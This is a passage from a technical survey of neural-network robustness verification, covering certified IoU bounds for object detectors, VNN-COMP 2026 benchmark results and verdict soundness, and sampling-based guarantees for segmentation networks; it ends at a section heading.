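IBP certified no boxes. Replacing either CROWN or the exact IoU bounds with the alternative that needs less computation removes most of the certificates. The sample is small, and the percentages in the last row correspond to 35, 27 and 10 out of 36 boxes, not out of 40.

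Brightness changes, which add the same amount to every pixel, are much easier to certify than independent noise. At a change of 0.008, ten times the largest noise radius in the table, CROWN with exact IoU bounds still certified 66.7% of the boxes. A brightness change varies only one number, whereas independent noise varies 196,608 input values.

The certified IoU was lowest when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one distant image, a brightness change of 0.002 gave a lower bound of 0.34. This is partly because the same error in pixels reduces the IoU more for a small box. For a square box with side s whose edges may all move by δ, the lowest IoU is (1 − 2δ/s)², so a threshold of 0.5 allows each edge to move by about 15% of the side. The true boxes in the dataset cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If they were square, each edge could move by 1.2 pixels in the smallest and 3.9 in the largest.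 The same would apply to distant pedestrians. Because CROWN is incomplete, a low bound does not prove that any allowed image produces a bad box, although Cohen and colleagues describe the low bounds as an instability of the network.

The paper gives computation times only in a chart, measured on a 20-core processor with 64 GB of memory. Computing the IoU bounds takes negligible time compared with bounding the coordinates. In a later comparison, Elboher and colleagues list about 0.01 seconds per query for the exact IoU bounds and 0.0001 seconds for the simple ones. These times are so short that they probably exclude the time spent bounding the coordinates.

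### IoU as part of the network

Elboher and colleagues add the IoU condition to the network as extra layers and run α,β-CROWN on the combined network. The verifier can then search for counterexamples and split neurons, unlike the method of Cohen and colleagues. They replace the division in IoU with the condition I − τ(G + A − I) > 0 and build the maxima and minima from ReLUs, but the verifier still has to approximate the products of side lengths used to compute the areas.

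The first version of *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv et al.) also reports an attempt to verify YOLOv5, a network with 46 million parameters. Memory limits forced the researchers to reduce the images to 64 by 48 pixels. Every query ended in a counterexample or a timeout, so they never proved the network robust. With the extra layers, the verifier did produce proofs for two much smaller detectors, one for runways and one for handwritten digits placed on a larger black image. It proved robustness at a noise level of 0.0001 and found counterexamples at 0.01.

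The later version covers 17 radii for each of the first 100 images in each dataset, and adds a detector for German traffic signs. The average time was 0.011 seconds for a proof and 0.0052 seconds for a counterexample. These averages make the method look faster than it is, because they include only the five smallest and five largest radii, where queries tend to be easy to decide, and leave out queries that took more than five minutes.

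The traffic-sign results depended heavily on the IoU threshold, so a certified share is hard to interpret without it. At a radius of 0.0001, the verifier certified all 100 images at a threshold of 0.5, 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. At a radius of 0.01, the number of counterexamples rose from 4 to 28 to 58 across the same thresholds.

Elboher and colleagues report that their method solves about 70% more queries than the bounds of Cohen and colleagues. All of the gain comes from counterexamples. On the runway dataset, the older method with CROWN-IBP and exact IoU bounds proved 263 of 720 queries and refuted none. The new method refuted 259 but proved only 135 according to the table, or 175 according to the total in the text. On the digits, it proved 183 queries, compared with 240 for the older method. The comparison also omits full CROWN, the strongest option in the original experiments. Elboher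 and colleagues say full CROWN did not support their radii.

Counterexamples can help a developer repair a detector. The specialised IoU bounds were better for proofs, even though the newer method is in principle complete for this property. A five-minute limit and loose approximations of the products can easily cancel that advantage.

### Detectors with anchor boxes

Most practical detectors calculate edge coordinates from other outputs. SSD and the older YOLO versions predict how to move and stretch fixed anchor boxes. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extends exact IoU bounds to these networks. It describes two other attempts from 2025, one based on star sets and one that uses IBP without branching, as limited to toy models.

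An anchor-based network determines the centre c and the width w of a box, and its edges are c − w/2 and c + w/2. Separate intervals for the edges would bring back the problem of the box that shifts sideways. Brückner and colleagues instead keep the limits on the centre and width as constraints on the edges:

2c_min ≤ left + right ≤ 2c_max and w_min ≤ right − left ≤ w_max

The same constraints apply to the bottom and top. For the box that shifts by up to 3, these constraints exclude the impossible box of width 4 and give the true minimum of 0.54. The allowed pairs of left and right edges now form a tilted rectangle, so checking the 16 corners is no longer enough. The method checks up to 13 points for each direction: the four corners of the rectangle, eight points where its sides can cross the true edge positions, and the true pair itself. It therefore checks at most 13² = 169 boxes per candidate.

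It also drops the assumption that the same candidate always has the highest score. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score highest, so both must pass the check. The method picks the highest-scoring box instead of running NMS, and handles only images with one object. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, but their definition of a correct detection requires exactly one box after NMS. A detector that also mistakes a field for a second runway would not meet that definition but could still pass the check.

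They tested an SSD with 11.3 million parameters, a small YOLOv2 from VNN-COMP and a YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million parameters, on 50 correctly detected images each. The results below are for runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, and a single parameter ε sets the largest brightness change. The times are averages over all 50 queries, run on a computer with a 32 GB GPU.

| ε | SSD proved | SSD time | YOLOv3-tiny proved | YOLOv3-tiny time |
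|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 | 29 s | 50 | 10 s |
| 0.1 | 40 | 731 s | 50 | 191 s |
| 0.3 | 9 | 458 s | 42 | 381 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 222 s | 40 | 593 s |

The verifier found counterexamples for almost all the other images, and only three SSD queries, at ε = 0.5, reached the time limit. For horizontal motion blur at full strength, it proved 49 of 50 YOLOv3-tiny cases in 433 seconds on average. Earlier exact work on box overlap had not handled realistic anchor-based detectors. These experiments do not include independent noise on every pixel, so they cannot be compared directly with the noise results of Cohen and colleagues.

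Brückner and colleagues also changed the standard network designs by replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, with average pooling, which is linear and needs no approximation. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell only from 86.9% to 86.6%. At a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier proved all 50 cases with average pooling, in 56 seconds on average, but with max pooling it proved 15 and ran out of time on 33.

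Their IoU intervals were more than 50% narrower than those from the method of Cohen and colleagues, yet total verification times were about the same. For SSD at ε = 0.1, the tighter bounds reduced the number of branches from 2,103 to 2,027 and the time from 739 to 731 seconds. Branch and bound makes up for looser IoU bounds with a few more splits, but without it, as in the original runway experiments, looser bounds can make the proof fail.

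### What a second stage adds

All of these detectors produce their boxes in one pass, while Faster R-CNN is a widely used two-stage detector. As *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) describes it, a base network first turns the image into feature maps. A region proposal network then suggests and scores regions that may contain an object. A second network uses the features and the proposals to predict the final boxes and classes.

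The choice of proposals is the first obstacle to bound propagation. Faster R-CNN ranks the proposals, removes overlapping ones with NMS and passes on a limited number. When score intervals overlap, the verifier cannot determine which proposals survive. If any 10 of 20 proposals could fill the last 10 places, there are 184,756 possible selections. The selection then determines the input to another network, whereas a one-stage detector selects boxes only at the end, where a verifier can check every candidate that might be selected.

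The detector then crops the feature map at positions that it has itself computed. An ordinary convolution reads its inputs from fixed positions, so a verifier knows which values affect which output. In a crop, the positions vary too. The original Faster R-CNN rounds them to whole cells of the feature map, so a tiny movement of a proposal can make the crop jump to the next cell. Later designs interpolate between cells. For a position t between two cells with values v₁ and v₂, the result is

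(1 − t)v₁ + t·v₂

If the features are fixed at v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 10 and t varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the result can be anything from 2 to 8. If the features vary as well, the formula contains products of varying quantities, which linear bounds can only approximate.

These wide intervals enter the second network, which widens them further and adds its own corrections to the uncertain positions of the proposals. The verifier has to repeat this for every proposal that might survive, then handle a final round of NMS. Lébé and colleagues faced a related difficulty in building detectors with limited sensitivity to input changes. They chose SSD because they found proposals and cropping harder to control than its operations.

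The runway system has the same structure on a larger scale, since its second network receives an image crop around the detected box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with those of Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), who had verified a network that finds key points for estimating an aircraft's position. For each percentage of cases certified, they took the smaller of the perturbations that the two stages tolerated. All cases passed at a noise level of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the first stage and 10⁻⁸ in the second, so the combined tolerance for all cases was 10⁻⁸.

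Cohen and colleagues call this combination naive. It is not an end-to-end proof, because the second certificate covers only small changes to a fixed crop, while the first allows the box, and therefore the crop, to move. If the crop shifts by one pixel at the edge of a white runway marking, a pixel value can change by almost the full range from black to white, far more than 10⁻⁸. A box with an IoU of 0.5 may even cut off some of the corners the second network has to find. A valid proof would have to cover every crop the first stage can produce. Even if 90% of images are certified at each stage, as few as 80% may be certified at both.

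None of the detectors verified by Cohen, Elboher or Brückner and their colleagues has a region proposal stage, and the earlier work that Brückner and colleagues review includes no end-to-end proof for a detector with one. Size would be a problem even without the second stage. Liu and colleagues estimate that basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel images. Their own sampling method needs only the network's outputs, so it could in principle treat a two-stage detector, including its proposals and crops, as a black box, but they tested it only on YOLO models.

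## Small YOLO and traffic-sign detectors in the verification competition

Cohen, Elboher, Brückner and their colleagues each tested their own method on networks they chose. VNN-COMP runs all tools on the same networks with the same time limits. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools, and five of its benchmarks involve detectors, traffic signs or very large image networks. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, which came first or joint first on all five. "Refuted" means the tool found a valid counterexample.

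| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Mean time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLOv2 | unclear | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB traffic-sign YOLO | 100,000 | 2 | about 350 s | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 3,600 s | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
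| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The competition's overview lists the small YOLO as having between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs. These figures almost match the row for a group of database networks and are probably a copying error. The benchmark has only one network, so its parameter count cannot be a range, and its input image has 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values.

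### From the output grid to boxes

The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the YOLO benchmark, which uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller feature extractor. Each cell of the 13 by 13 output grid corresponds to a square of 4 by 4 pixels and has 25 numbers for each of its five candidate boxes. In YOLOv2, four of these numbers determine the box's position and size, one is the confidence score, and 20 are class scores.

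The position numbers are not pixel coordinates. To get the horizontal centre and the width in pixels, a program computes

centre = 4 · (column + σ(t_x)), width = 4 · p · exp(t_w)

where t_x and t_w are two of the network's outputs, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the width of a fixed anchor box, measured in cells. Suppose a candidate in column 6, counted from 0, has t_x = 0, t_w = 0.2 and an anchor 3 cells wide. Its centre is at 4 · 6.5 = 26 pixels and its width is about 14.7 pixels. The vertical direction works the same way.

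A verifier can skip these formulas because the benchmark's property involves only class and confidence, not position. Skipping them removes the exponential function and 3,380 of the 21,125 outputs from the problem. The confidence score also passes through σ, but σ is an increasing function, so a threshold of 0.5 on the score is the same as a threshold of 0 on the raw output.

### Fast proofs for the small YOLO

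α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. Its listed times for these proofs range from about 2 to 7 seconds, far below the limit. No tool decided the other six. This is a common pattern with branch and bound, where the number of cases can grow exponentially once the first bounds are too loose.

Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64 instances, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits neurons, proved eight. Each proof took it about two minutes, so it might have proved more with a longer time limit.

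The high success rate is partly due to how the team built the benchmark. They shrank the network to make verification simpler and trained it on adversarial examples with an L1 penalty, which usually pushes many weights or activations towards zero. Adversarial training and the penalty both tend to make bounds tighter. The published description omits the perturbation radius, so the 66 proofs cannot be compared with the runway results of Cohen and colleagues.

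### Two inputs and 1.2 million inputs

CCTSDB is a Chinese dataset for traffic-sign detection. Four tools decided all 39 instances of the benchmark based on it, each reporting 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Only two input values vary in each specification. Ladner and colleagues do not identify these values or describe the benchmark in their report. Two values cannot represent independent noise on an image's pixels, but they could control a change such as a shift in two directions.

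Dividing the input ranges is practical when there are only two inputs. Cutting each range into 100 parts gives 10,000 squares, whereas halving each of the small YOLO's 8,112 input ranges would give 2⁸¹¹² boxes.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark is at the other extreme, with 1.2 million input values. That matches a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels (1,228,800 values), a common input size for YOLO detectors. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each refuted all six instances, and NNV refuted two.

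All six Collins properties were false, so these results do not show whether any verifier could prove a true property of a detector this size. To refute a property, a tool needs only one input that violates it, which it can look for by running the network and following its gradients. A proof needs bounds for every layer, and Liu and colleagues estimate that at this image size those bounds may exceed the memory of any competition machine. The results of n2v illustrate the difference, since it refuted all six Collins instances but decided none of the 72 for the small YOLO.

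In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, a classifier has to keep recognising the object in view while the camera moves by up to about 0.01 mm or turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees. Each movement is described by one varying number, but the specification takes the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches during the movement and lets all 5,376 values vary independently within those limits. It therefore allows many images that no camera movement could produce. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted six. The 93 proofs also cover the real movement, but the six counterexamples may be images that the camera could never record.

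### Binarized traffic-sign classifiers

Binarized networks restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and +1, which saves memory and energy in a vehicle. Eraşcu and Postovan trained three of them to classify German traffic signs into 43 classes. The best reached 96.45% accuracy on the German test images and 88.17% on Belgian signs of the same classes. For each network, they chose three test images and five L-infinity radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the 0 to 255 pixel scale), giving 45 instances in total.

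No tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. Ladner and colleagues do not list the results by radius, but the run times suggest that each group of five consecutive instances covers the five radii for one image in increasing order. If so, α,β-CROWN refuted all 27 instances at radii of 5 or more, eight of nine at radius 3, and one of nine at radius 1, which took 316 seconds. A change of five grey levels, about 2% of the range from black to white, would then be enough to change the class of every image tested, but for eight of the nine images it would still be unknown whether a change of one level is enough.

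The sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, makes proofs difficult. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01, so a small uncertainty stays small. With the same input range, the sign function can output either −1 or +1, and the verifier has to account for both in the next layer. The sign function's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. This may explain why the tools differed so much in how many counterexamples they found.

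*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) introduced these problems and attributes their difficulty partly to the large number of parameters and inputs. It reports that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle them. In 2023 the best tool solved 36 of the 45, the same number as in 2026.

### Why the largest network was fully verified

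VGG-16 is a well-known classifier for everyday photographs that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. It has about 80 to 150 times as many parameters as the binarized classifiers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The parameter count is a misleading measure of verification difficulty here because about 103 million of the 138 million parameters belong to one fully connected layer, which has only 4,096 ReLUs. The first convolutional layer has fewer than 2,000 parameters but 3.2 million ReLUs.

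The number of pixels that may change matters more. The properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The first layer has 3 by 3 filters and 64 channels, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of its 3.2 million outputs, and the rest are known exactly. The affected area grows in later layers, to 25 positions in the second, but the analysis starts with very few uncertain neurons. If every pixel can change, all 3.2 million outputs are uncertain from the start.

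Ladner and colleagues do not identify the instances in which all pixels vary, but judging by the run times, the last three probably allow changes to many more pixels than the first 15, perhaps to all of them. α,β-CROWN needed between 9 and 26 seconds for each of the first 15 and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for each of the last three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the first 15, and Vibecheck proved one more. The description gives no radius for the last three either, so "18 of 18" is not evidence that VGG-16 resists visible noise across a whole image.

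Another benchmark includes networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and several tools solved all 32 of its instances. Across these benchmarks, the number of inputs that varied, the activation function and whether the property was true affected the outcome much more than the number of parameters did.

### How far the verdicts can be trusted

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, although rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a fixed tolerance of violating the property. Suppose a property requires a score of at least 0.5 and the lowest score on any allowed input is 0.50004. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input with that score would have counted as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the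 rules.

In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance for inputs. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and check, with no tolerance, whether the output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. ONNX Runtime rounds its numbers, so cases extremely close to the limit remain ambiguous.

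The last column of the next table counts wrong verdicts together with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. The count covers the 3,373 instances of the regular track, which includes the small YOLO, the binarized classifiers and VGG-16.

| Tool | Place | Instances credited | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
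| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

NNV, Bright and n2v had no errors either. Many of the other tools' errors are probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on a text classification benchmark, where it also found 573 valid counterexamples. These add up to 659, close to the 662 that α,β-CROWN found, so NeuralSAT may have found nearly all the violations but submitted some inputs that failed the exact check.

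A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because false proofs can go unnoticed. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised only two results, both on a benchmark with an image generator. ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision transformer instances in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123.

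Two benchmarks address this problem. One translates logic formulas with known answers into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. The other, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT made its other eight errors on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN made its only error there.

No tool received a penalty on any of the five benchmarks in the first table. For the small YOLO, three tools agree on 64 of the 66 proofs, and only α,β-CROWN proved the other two. It was also the only tool to prove the last two VGG-16 instances. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not fully independent evidence because several tools use the same bounding methods and could share a mistake. Most tools also ignore rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for them when it runs on a CPU, but in 2026 they chose a machine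 with a GPU.

### A verifier written largely by an AI model

Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN in both tracks, scoring 2,278.6 points to 2,344.0 in the regular track and 574 to 600 in the extended track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. Bak is one of the competition's organisers and proposed the VGG-16 benchmark.

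An AI model can thus produce a verifier that competes with tools that research groups have developed for years. Vibecheck was usually slower than α,β-CROWN on the small YOLO, taking about 20 to 150 seconds, but this did not affect its score.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also came first that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Total scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, because the regular track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks and each score is relative to that year's best tool. In 2026, NeuralSAT fell to fourth place. Vibecheck overtook it, and NeuralSAT lost all its points on the text benchmark and SoundnessBench because of errors. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if that is correct, the program itself did not get worse.

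### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier produces a proof that a simple independent program can check, nobody has to trust the verifier itself, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. For branch and bound, the proof can be a list of cases with a short calculation for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every allowed input and that each calculation rules out a counterexample in its case.

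For example, the earlier proof that y = x − ReLU(x) never exceeds 0 split the inputs at x = 0. A counterexample would need y > 0. If x ≤ 0, then y = x, so the counterexample would need −x < 0. Adding this to x ≤ 0 gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. If x ≥ 0, then y = 0, which contradicts y > 0.

In larger networks, the verifier supplies a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, and the checker only has to multiply, add and look for a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem. But the proof grows with the number of cases, which can be very large for a difficult instance.

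Ladner and colleagues cite research on such proofs going back to 2022, and name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

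## Semantic segmentation: from exact reachable sets to sampled guarantees

A segmentation network outputs a score for every class at every pixel. To verify it, a program can compute a reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the allowed images. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach for segmentation in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, extending the star sets of the verification tool NNV to the layers that such networks use to enlarge an image.

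### How an image-shaped star set passes through a network

A star set for images has the usual form c + Σ aᵢvᵢ, with linear inequalities on the coefficients aᵢ, but its centre c and generators vᵢ are images. Each generator describes one way the picture can change.

Most layers of a segmentation network are affine, so the set passes through them without error. For a convolution, the verifier applies the filter and its constant to the centre, and the filter alone to each generator. The coefficients and their inequalities stay the same. The same method works for average pooling and for transposed convolution, which enlarges an image by spreading each value over several positions.

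Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 200, 200 and 0, and an attack darkens both bright pixels by the same amount a, between 0 and 10. Average pooling over pairs gives two values of 100 − a/2. A transposed convolution that copies each value to two positions then gives four values of 100 − a/2. All four still depend on the single coefficient a, so the verifier's representation keeps them equal.

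Max pooling is harder because the verifier may be unable to determine which value in a window is the largest. At each unstable ReLU, the verifier again has to split the set or enclose the ReLU in a triangle. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the NNV documentation, explains that the triangle adds one new coefficient per unstable neuron. Each coefficient adds a generator, which is another full-size image.

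### What relaxed reachability gives up

To draw the triangle, the verifier needs lower and upper limits on the neuron's input. Finding the tightest limits over a star set requires solving linear programs. A faster estimate lets each coefficient vary over its own interval and ignores the inequalities that connect them. Relaxed reachability solves the linear programs for only some neurons and uses the estimate for the rest. The user controls this split with a relaxation factor, where 0 is the most precise setting and 1 is the fastest.

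Suppose a neuron's input is a₁ + a₂ − 0.6, where both coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and an earlier layer has added the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5. The estimate ignores that inequality and gives a range from −0.6 to 1.4, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and applies the triangle relaxation. A linear program includes the inequality and gives an upper limit of −0.1, which proves that the neuron always outputs 0. The relaxation is still sound, but the resulting set is larger than necessary and has an extra generator.

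This loss can be severe. Tumlin and colleagues compared the two settings on 40 problems from aircraft collision avoidance, which use small networks and no images. The star-set method proved 19 properties when it solved every linear program, taking 0.7 to 0.9 seconds on average. With a relaxation factor of 0.5, it took 0.3 seconds but proved only two. On 50 reinforcement learning problems, each setting proved 32. Tran and colleagues found that relaxation saves the most time in networks where the ReLU layers take up most of the analysis.

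### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

At the output, the verifier computes an interval for each class score at each pixel and compares the intervals:

- A pixel is robust if the lower limit of its original class is above the upper limits of all other classes.
- It is non-robust if another class wins in the same way, so that the label is wrong for every allowed image.
- It is unknown if the intervals overlap.

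A pixel can therefore be "unknown" for two reasons. Some perturbations may change its label from kerb to road while others leave it unchanged, or the pixel may be safe but the bounds too loose to prove it.

Comparing intervals can itself create unknown pixels. If the score for road is 5 + 3a and the score for kerb is 4 + 3a, with a between 0 and 1, road always scores 1 higher. But the intervals, [5, 8] and [4, 7], overlap, so the pixel is marked unknown. A linear program over the star set could prove the pixel robust by computing the smallest difference between the two scores, but this takes one program for each rival class at each pixel.

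### Proofs on images of digits

Tran and colleagues tested their method on datasets such as M2NIST, whose images contain up to three handwritten digits. The network has to label each pixel with its digit or as background. *Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023) describes five of the networks from that study and adds three more. The MNIST images have 28 by 28 grey pixels and the M2NIST images 64 by 84. The networks whose depth it gives have 16 to 24 layers. On M2NIST, all five networks label more than 96% of pixels correctly, but their mean IoU is only 0.62 to 0.83. Background pixels probably account for much of the gap between the two measures. Pal and colleagues note that the digits are well separated, with little clutter or occlusion, which makes the task much easier than segmenting a view from a vehicle.

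The perturbation darkens every pixel with a value above 150 on the scale from 0 to 255:

x′ = x + ε·n, with 1 − Δ ≤ ε ≤ 1

where n is −1 at the bright pixels and 0 elsewhere. No pixel changes by more than one grey level. A single number ε also controls all the darkened pixels together, so the set of allowed images is a line segment, however many pixels it affects. This makes the number of attacked pixels a misleading measure of difficulty. Darkening 500 pixels by a common amount is a problem with one varying input, whereas darkening them independently is a problem with 500.

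Pal and colleagues measure the share of robust pixels and also robustness sensitivity, which is the number of non-robust and unknown pixels divided by the number of attacked pixels. If an attack on 100 pixels leaves 250 pixels non-robust or unknown, the sensitivity is 2.5. Sensitivity shows how far uncertainty spreads through the network, but it also rises when the bounds are looser.

Tran and colleagues found that using average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers made networks more robust and easier to verify while keeping accuracy high. This fits how star sets work, since average pooling and transposed convolution are computed exactly and every ReLU layer can add generators.

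VeriVITAL, the research group behind NNV, also gives a harder example in *Semantic Segmentation*. All 5,376 pixels of an M2NIST image vary independently by up to 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, a little over one grey level. The example uses a relaxation factor of 0.5 to keep the computation manageable.

### Why a dense output makes verification harder

A digit classifier outputs ten scores, so a verifier has to compare the correct class's score with nine others. An M2NIST segmentation network outputs 11 scores for each of 5,376 pixels, which makes 59,136 scores and 53,760 comparisons. For CamVid street scenes, with 960 by 720 pixels and 12 classes, there are about 8.3 million scores and 7.6 million comparisons.

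Memory is a problem even before the comparisons begin. A classifier's layers usually get smaller towards the output, but a segmentation network shrinks the image and then enlarges it again in its second half, the decoder. Each time the decoder doubles the height and width, every generator takes up four times as much memory per channel, and by then the ReLU layers have added many generators.

With independent noise on every pixel of an M2NIST image, the set starts with 5,376 generators. In a full-resolution layer with 64 channels, storing these generators and the centre would take 1.85 billion numbers, or 7.4 GB in single precision, not counting any generators added by ReLUs. For CamVid, the output scores alone would take about 69 TB by the same calculation. Programs can save memory where generators contain many zeros, but each layer spreads a change over more pixels, leaving fewer zeros.

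Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of main memory. They attribute this to the size of the networks and the large perturbations. A deterministic proof may still be possible for a smaller set of inputs, such as those produced by a slight brightness change that depends on one number.

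### From samples to a guarantee

Their alternative is to estimate the reachable set from samples. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that turns the errors seen in one sample into a limit on future errors. The user first chooses an image, a set of allowed perturbations and a probability distribution W over that set. The basic version of the method then has five steps:

1. Draw perturbed images from the set and run the network on them. These are the training samples.
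2. For each output k, compute the average c(k) and the largest deviation τ(k) from it.
3. Draw m new images from W, the calibration samples, and run the network on these too.
4. Give each calibration sample a score R, the largest value of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ(k) over all outputs k.
5. Sort the scores, choose the one at position ℓ, and call it q. The estimated reachable set S contains every output within q·τ(k) of c(k) for all k.

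Suppose the training samples for one class score average 6.0 and deviate from that average by at most 0.5. If q is 1.2, the interval for that score is 6.0 ± 0.6. The same q applies to all 8.3 million scores of a CamVid image.

Most of the experiments use m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, so q is the second-largest score. The guarantee is then

Pr[ Pr[ f(x′) ∈ S ] ≥ 0.999 ] ≥ 0.997

The inner probability, called coverage, is taken over a new perturbed image x′ drawn from W. The outer probability, called confidence, is taken over the calibration samples, since an unlucky draw could produce a set that is too small.

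The confidence follows from a short calculation. The set has less than 99.9% coverage only if at most one of the 8,000 calibration scores falls in the top 0.1% of the distribution. On average, eight of them should. The probability of getting none or one is

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 · 0.001 · 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003

which leaves 0.997. The calculation does not depend on the network's architecture or on the shape of the output distribution.

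Because R takes the maximum over all outputs, the guarantee covers the whole image. With probability at least 0.999 over x′, every pixel that the method marks as robust keeps its class simultaneously. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be much less useful, because their failure probabilities can add up. With 691,200 pixels, each would need a failure probability below about 1.4 in a billion to give the same guarantee for the whole image.

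### A closer fit than a box

The single factor q is also the basic method's weakness. If one output deviates far more in a calibration sample than it did in training, q grows and every interval widens. Having more outputs makes this more likely.

A remedy is to approximate the reachable set first and apply conformal inference only to the remaining error. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), the same group trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on the perturbed images. NNV can compute a sound reachable set for the small network with star sets. Conformal inference then gives a margin for the difference between the two networks, and adding this margin to the star set produces the final set. This version could not handle as many independently perturbed pixels as the later experiments used.

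The newer version replaces the small network with the convex hull of the training outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. To keep this manageable, the program first finds the few directions in which the outputs vary most and describes each output by its position along them. It then moves each calibration output to the nearest point of the hull. Conformal inference bounds the resulting error, which combines the distance moved with the detail lost by keeping only a few directions.

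If a score lies between 6.1 and 6.9 in the compressed training outputs and its error margin is 0.2, its final interval is [5.9, 7.1]. A crude approximation doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because larger errors widen the margin. But the method checks whether a pixel is robust using only these intervals, so it loses the relationships between class scores that the convex hull captures.

### Rare and adversarial failures

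The guarantee allows up to 0.1% of the perturbed images to produce outputs outside the set. It doesn't limit how wrong those outputs can be, so one of them could omit a pedestrian entirely.

Random samples can also miss failures that an attacker would find easily. Suppose a network fails whenever 20 particular pixels are all in the brighter half of their allowed range. If each pixel's brightness is sampled independently and uniformly from that range, about one image in a million (1 in 2²⁰) will trigger the failure. A test of 8,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker could use the network's gradients to set all 20 pixels directly. A deterministic verifier would have to report the failure or leave the property undecided.

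The choice of W matters for the same reason. Hashemi and colleagues assume that W is uniform over the perturbation set. They suggest using conformal inference that is robust to changes in the distribution, but leave it to future work. Real disturbances such as dirt on a lens are not uniform random noise, and the samples provide little evidence about disturbances that W almost never produces.

More samples reduce the permitted failure rate but require proportionally more computation. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* gives an example in which 100,000 calibration samples raise coverage to 99.99% with 99.95% confidence. The program also has to calibrate again for every image, which in a vehicle means every camera frame.

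### Results on street scenes and medical images

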